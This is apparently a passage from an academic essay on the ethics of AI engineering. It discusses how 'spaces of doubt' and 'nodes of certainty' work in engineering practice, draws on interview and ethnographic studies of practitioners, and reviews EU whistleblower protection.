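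This supports step 5 well, because the people closest to the components knew something that the official procedure had lost. But Amoore doesn't think that Feynman's method will simply transfer to machine learning. Developers use a model's errors to train it further, so pointing out errors may only improve the next version without challenging its purpose. She also wants people to doubt the "ground truth", the data from which a model learns what counts as normal. This doubt goes deeper than the no-blame culture does, since engineers can learn from every mistake without ever asking whether the system should exist. Her proposal is also much less practical, because engineers would find it hard to turn her advice to give "doubtful accounts" of an algorithm's output into a working procedure. In *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, Braun and Zanotti (2026)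 are more sweeping still and call AI as such a "technology of certainty", whereas Amoore at least identifies the point at which the doubt disappears.

Bennett (2025) offers more direct evidence about practitioners in *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*. She interviewed 23 of them and also observed one at work in an industry AI lab. The interviewees said they worked under local and systemic constraints and handled uncertainty with rules of thumb, intuition and creative problem-solving. Bennett argues that the usual approaches to governance wrongly assume this work has predictable pipelines and fixed outputs. Drawing on Simone de Beauvoir's *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, she proposes treating ambiguity as a central part of AI practice and a productive occasion for ethical reflection, rather than as a failure or a risk.

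Her interviews support the first step of the argument and also show that the uncertainty begins during development, well before anyone uses the system. They give less support to the last two steps. Practitioners who rely on intuition are coping with ambiguity, but they may not be questioning anything. Interviews about how people work also can't show whether reflecting on ambiguity leads to better systems.

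### Objections

Critics could say that doubt delays decisions and gives people an excuse to do nothing. A company could discuss the ethics of a product for years while continuing to sell it. The best reply is that a rule can stay in force while people question it, as a law does during a court case. An engineer who doubts that the testing standard is adequate still has to run the tests.

The Challenger case suggests a more awkward version of this objection. According to Amoore, NASA's managers excluded the temperature data from their decision because "the evidence was incomplete". They too had doubts, but about the warning. Tobacco companies later became notorious for using the same tactic on a larger scale. A space for doubt therefore needs a rule about who has to prove what. If the people who want to launch must show that it is safe, incomplete evidence is a reason not to launch. Shklovski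 and Némethy's adjective "reasonable" suggests such a rule, but it doesn't settle who has the burden of proof.

"Just enough" doubt also doesn't specify an amount. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, similarly reject two extremes, the belief that only better technology can solve society's problems and a scepticism that dwells on AI's unacceptable risks. Their position is easy to agree with, but a team still has to decide how many hours to spend on doubt this month. One could reply that courts use "reasonable doubt" without putting a number on it. The amount could also depend on how much harm a system can do and how easily people can undo it, so a team would question a grading system far more than a spam filter. This ranks systems by how much doubt they need but doesn't set an amount for each, and probably no general rule can do better.

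There is also a risk that a scheduled space for doubt becomes another checklist. A monthly ethics meeting can produce minutes and change nothing. In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) sees this pattern in the industry's codes of conduct, design methods and ethics boards. She argues that all of them need constant reflection, but that people use them in conditions that leave very little room for it. She reports the criticism that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about removing posts, has drawn attention away from how the company designs its news feed. On this account, a company can shield large questions from doubt by permitting doubt about small ones. Shklovski and Némethy could reply that their argument also applies to the meeting, since it is itself an accepted practice. Participants would then have to be free to question the agenda. In many companies they are not, and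 nothing in the argument would make an employer allow it.

The objection I take most seriously is about power. A critic of open discussion might say that people with little influence often do better under a fixed rule, because senior and articulate people tend to win discussions and those the system affects are usually absent. On this view, a ban on discrimination is valuable because a product team can't reopen it whenever a deadline approaches. Principlism, the approach that starts from a few core principles, still has defenders. "Defending Principlism in AI Ethics", a paper by Anna Folland, is on the programme of a Copenhagen conference in April 2026 (ADD and SCAI, *Controversies of AI Society*, 2026).

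Part of the answer, according to Alpsancar, is that principles need interpretation in every case, and several interpretations are usually plausible, as they were with "fair" grades. She also draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's comparison of law and technology. A driver can ignore a red light to help somebody lying in the road and defend the decision afterwards, and citizens can challenge a law in court or campaign against it. Software users usually have no such options. Law combines firm rules with ways of contesting them, which is close to what Shklovski and Némethy want for engineering.

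But law also protects some rules more strongly than others, and anyone arguing for doubt should make the same distinction. Any engineer should be able to question the format of a test report, but relaxing a rule against discrimination should require much stronger reasons, and the people the rule protects should take part in the decision.

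## What follows for teaching and for working life?

Questioning a rule takes time, and somebody has to provide a place for it. In the Association of Nordic Engineers' 2021 report, the hackathon's organisers ask governments and employers to create "spaces for ethics", meaning settings for education and training, discussion, and raising concerns.

### The three spaces for ethics

Several participants thought that engineering degrees taught too little about society. Jordi Domingo-Pascual, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, said that engineers get no education in the humanities and social sciences. He wanted them to be able to question themselves and their colleagues about basic problems, but not to become experts, since they would later work with people from other fields. Participants also asked for training for working engineers, partly as proof of competence. The organisers mention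 Canada's iron ring ceremony, in which engineers commit themselves to their profession's obligations, much as doctors do with the Hippocratic oath. An oath may strengthen an engineer's commitment, but it doesn't help her recognise an ethical issue, which many participants found difficult.

Participants imagined discussions inside workplaces, at interdisciplinary events run by outside organisations, and between engineers and politicians. The organisers connect all three to the translation gap, because people who keep discussing cases may in time agree on how to recognise an ethical issue. Deciding together also spreads the responsibility for mistakes. Many engineers doubted that their own workplaces were ready for such discussions, since staff did not always know the goals of the products they were building.

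The third space is for engineers who foresee or suspect harm but can't say so, perhaps because of a non-disclosure agreement or their place in the hierarchy. Mikhail Takmakov proposed an independent person or organisation with whom engineers could discuss their concerns. Teemu Viljamäki suggested an "ethics officer" inside the company and wanted the law to protect the jobs of people who speak up. An ethics officer can look at the product but depends on the employer, while an outside adviser may not be allowed to see the code. Participants wanted both, but the organisers do not explain in the 2021 report how the two would divide the work.

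### Unions and the shortage of time

The organisers give trade unions a large role. Unions have traditionally protected working conditions, and the organisers argue that dealing with AI's ethical problems becomes part of those conditions as AI takes up more of an engineer's work. Unions could therefore host discussions outside the employer's control and help members resist harmful projects. By January 2021, the Danish Society of Engineers was offering legal advice and financial compensation to members who lost their jobs after blowing the whistle, and Eurocadres, a European union organisation for professionals and managers, had published a whistleblowing toolkit.

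The case for unions is strongest when an engineer needs protection, because a union can pay for a lawyer. It is weaker when someone has to decide whether a product should exist. A union answers to its members, who may want to keep a doubtful product if their jobs depend on it, while people the product affects, such as pupils whose grades an algorithm sets, have no vote in the union.

The organisers also admit in the 2021 report that all the participants wanted spaces for ethics, but individually felt they had no time for another responsibility. The organisers conclude that outside intervention is necessary to establish these spaces at work. An evening event at a union hall would not be enough, since it would only move the extra work into engineers' free time. Engineers need another task taken off their schedule, which usually only the employer can do.

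### From ethics to doubt

In the 2021 report, the spaces for doubt mostly come before the nodes of certainty. Discussion reduces uncertainty by helping engineers work out what counts as an ethical issue, which they then deal with through familiar practices such as documentation.

In the article, Shklovski and Némethy give more weight to the spaces' other purpose, letting engineers challenge the nodes themselves. Suppose a team discusses a problem and agrees on a new test. In the report's main sequence, the discussion has then achieved its purpose, but in the article somebody must also be able to ask a year later whether the test is still the right one.

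This emphasis seems to come more from Shklovski and Némethy than from the participants, who asked for discussion, advice and protection. It also makes the spaces harder to provide, because an employer may see less use in a meeting that reopens last year's decision than in one that produces a test.

### Teaching students to deliberate

A course built on codes and checklists teaches students the rules, and an examiner can mark their answers right or wrong. Engineers need this knowledge because they can't follow or challenge a rule they have never heard of. In a course where students practise open deliberation, they start from a case in which the rules leave several defensible choices. They have to argue for one, listen to each other and say what would change their minds, and the examiner marks their reasons.

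The following illustrative exercise adapts the hackathon's method for a two-hour class. A clinic loses money when patients miss appointments, so it wants software that predicts who won't come and books a second patient into the same slot. Students work in small groups.

1. They define the problem as engineers: what data the model uses, what it predicts, and which kind of error is worse.
2. They work out who is responsible for what, including the manager who decides how many slots to double-book.
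3. They imagine that every clinic in the world uses the software. Patients who miss appointments because their buses are unreliable now share a slot wherever they go, and wait longer when they do arrive.
4. They examine a rule the company already follows, which is to release a model if it is right about at least 90 per cent of patients. The teacher then reveals that the model is right about 95 per cent of the 900 patients who live nearby, but only half of the 100 who depend on buses. That makes 905 correct predictions out of 1,000, so the model passes.
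5. Each group decides whether to release, change or drop the software. It names the person who could actually make that decision and writes down what evidence would reverse its own.

The first three steps follow the hackathon. The fourth adds the article's idea of doubting an accepted practice, and in the fifth, students have to think about authority. In a checklist course, students could take the same case, check whether the team had tested the model's accuracy, and answer yes. A better checklist would include accuracy for each group of patients, but somebody first has to notice that the old one isn't good enough.

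There is little evidence here on whether such teaching works. In the 2021 report, the organisers call efforts to add ethics to technical degrees "ad hoc and uneven", citing an analysis of syllabuses by Casey Fiesler and colleagues. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, reports that a later syllabus analysis by Raji and colleagues found that AI ethics courses often treat ethics in the language and techniques of computer science. More recently, Alex Cline and colleagues used software to find patterns of concepts and themes in AI ethics syllabuses, which Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Weir (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Compliance*, present as a resource for designing courses. Syllabuses record what teachers plan to cover, and none of these three analyses measured what students learned or how they handled uncertainty.

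A role-play workshop that Rattay describes in her thesis comes closer to practising deliberation. Participants improvised scenes in which people give and receive care using sensor networks, and had to deal with conflicts between values as they arose. Rattay and her collaborators ran it four times with different groups. She found that acting out a scene made ethical concerns more tangible than discussing them in the abstract. She also lists its limits: it needs skilled facilitators, the team did not test the final version with industry professionals, and nothing the participants decided had consequences outside the room. Participants left with open questions about how to use the experience at work.

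Discussion alone doesn't guarantee that students will hear the relevant doubts. One of Widder's interviewees recalled an AI ethics class that discussed an article about Google detecting pregnancies. The students who signed up to lead the discussion were men, and the interviewee, who had given birth, said nobody acknowledged what personal experience might add. In the clinic exercise, a class where everybody drives might never think of the buses, so a teacher should invite people who depend on them, or at least share their accounts.

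Students' confidence would be a poor measure of an ethics course's success. Researchers who study *ethical sensitivity* divide it into noticing a problem, understanding the situation that creates it, and judging what to do. Teachers could give students an incomplete case before and after the course and record which problems they notice and what further information they ask for. Students who do better may well feel less sure of themselves, as a team of working developers did.

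### A team that took its doubts seriously

In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) studied developers in a major European city that had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data. The city had spent five years putting it into practice, and its in-house experts had developed a workshop for technical teams. In the workshop, a team first states what its project is for and whom it serves, and connects it to the manifesto's values. It then rates itself on each value, lists the risks and chooses ways to reduce them. It also appoints one member, whom the researchers call the "ethics owner", to keep the process going.

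Rattay worked alongside two teams for five weeks and attended meetings online before and after. The researchers recorded 13 formal interviews and observed 30 team meetings and 15 others. Their paper focuses on one team of five people who had kept using the workshop. The fieldwork is the same as in Rattay's thesis, and Shklovski is a co-author, so the paper develops her ideas rather than testing them independently.

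The team had built a computer vision model to measure how much of each pavement was free for wheelchair users. They then realised that the city could use the model to fine people for badly parked bicycles or misplaced flowerpots, even ones in nobody's way. One member, whom the researchers call Paul, said the team had meant well but afterwards wondered, "should we even do this?" Another project was a route planner for people with limited mobility. The ethics owner, Nadine, worried that a good app might reduce the pressure on other departments to make the streets accessible.

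Rattay and colleagues use the article's terms to describe what happened next. The workshops were "spaces of doubt", and Nadine turned the results into "nodes of certainty" by writing them as tasks on the team's to-do list. The team planned its work in three-week periods and considered only tasks on that list. Recording ethical concerns as tasks is a practical answer to the shortage of time, because the team then allots hours to them on the same terms as software faults. After one workshop, for example, the team planned to define an imagined user with more complicated accessibility needs. Nadine added that a designer should take part, because she feared somebody would forget.

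She disliked her title and said the responsibility was "just too much on my shoulder". The whole team felt anxious and frustrated, and kept asking Rattay what they were doing wrong. The researchers call this *moral stress*, a term from management research for the unease people feel when they aren't sure they can meet their moral obligations. They argue that it is an unavoidable part of ethical work, and that the team's discomfort showed commitment rather than failure. They recommend debriefing sessions where people can talk about these feelings, and support from the organisation's leaders.

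Their evidence shows that a capable, friendly team can find such work distressing, but not how much of the distress the workshops caused. The researchers applied the idea of moral stress during the analysis, did not measure stress on a scale, and had no comparison team without the toolkit. The team was also under pressure from managers who wanted AI products after the release of ChatGPT. Still, the finding counts against the hope that room for doubt will make engineers feel better. According to research Shklovski and Némethy cite, people often cope with moral stress by narrowing their view of what they are responsible for, which an ethics workshop is meant to broaden.

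### Whose doubts count?

Widder interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023, including developers, researchers and activists. Ethics was part of the job for only some of them. Many saw the ethics paperwork before a release as a chore. After one engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps, her colleagues left them to her ever since.

Some interviewees tried to make ethics more respectable by making it more objective. One engineer complained that another person might answer the questions in his organisation's *model cards* differently. These are short standard documents describing what a model is for and how well it performs. His team was building tools to fill them in automatically. In Shklovski and Némethy's terms, this strengthens a node of certainty at the expense of doubt. If two engineers disagree about a model's risks, they have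 found something to discuss, and a tool that produces a single answer hides the disagreement.

But standard measurements can also support a doubt. Widder points to Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of facial recognition, which documented differences in performance by gender and skin type and later featured in testimony to the US Congress. He wants to keep using numbers, and proposes "humble technical practices" that make clear what a measurement can't show and so leave room for other kinds of knowledge.

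The clearest example of an unheeded doubt comes from a woman of colour who worked on virtual reality. The software gave every user white hands, and she asked for a choice of skin colours. She first cited research on the benefits of diversity and then spoke from her own experience, though she worried that colleagues would dismiss it as peculiar to her. They told her that "nobody asked for it" and made the hands grey. One interview can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can be allowed to speak, and have good evidence, and still not have her request counted as one.

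Advocates of responsible AI in large companies have learned to work around such resistance. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 of them, only eight of whom had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Sixteen came from the company where two of the researchers worked. The researchers identified 14 strategies, such as tying a concern to business goals, preparing a one-page summary that a manager can pass on, and avoiding the phrase "responsible AI". One advocate asked colleagues to imagine what might go wrong in a year's time, without calling it an ethics exercise. These methods can get a problem fixed, but they work better for doubts that fit the company's interests than for an objection to selling a product at all, which is much harder to present as a business goal.

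The same interviews support the case that firm rules protect people with little influence, such as junior employees, who don't have to win an argument alone if they can point to a rule. Some companies had an internal review committee, and one advocate summed up its message to product teams as "you've got to meet this minimum bar, or you cannot ship".

Discussion can help engineers even if they can't change the product. In the city, it helped with whatever the team controlled. Its members changed their tasks, decided to tell the public whom the pilot version of the route planner would not serve, and planned to share their data on obstacles with officials. They could not rebuild the pavements, and a manager had to approve the larger choices. Discussion also gave them company, which matters because, according to *Excuses, excuses* (2025), AI developers lack a robust community that can scrutinize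 the ethics of their choices. But discussion also made them aware of problems they had no power to solve, and Rattay and colleagues warn that people in this position may become resigned.

More workshops won't remove this difficulty. The literature review *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) similarly finds that the barriers are organisational and systemic, while technical remedies are narrow. Teams could improve matters modestly by ending each discussion by sending unresolved concerns to a named manager, who would have to reply in writing. The manager could still decline to act, but the team would know that somebody with authority had considered the concerns.

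### What protection do whistleblowers have?

Much of the legal protection that the hackathon's groups called for was already in Directive (EU) 2019/1937, which the EU had adopted in October 2019. Member states had until December 2021 to write it into national law. Organisations with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, and employees may also go straight to a public authority. Employers may not retaliate, for example by dismissing or demoting someone who reports. If an employee shows in court that she made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for its action. She is not liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

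Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety and data protection, although countries may go further. Suppose a company asks an engineer to add a feature that infers employees' emotions from their faces. The AI Act bans this at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so she can report it and be protected. If she only thinks that an ordinary productivity tracker makes people miserable, she may have no breach to report. The Act's high-risk duties have also been postponed, so until December 2027 a supplier of exam-scoring software can't breach them, though it can still break other laws.

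The directive also requires member states to provide free, independent advice about legal procedures and remedies. Takmakov, however, had asked for someone to discuss ethical concerns with. Johan, the project manager in the city that Rattay and colleagues studied, described the kind of case that the law doesn't cover, in which a project meets all the official regulations but "your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". To discuss such cases, engineers still depend on their employers, unions and professional bodies.
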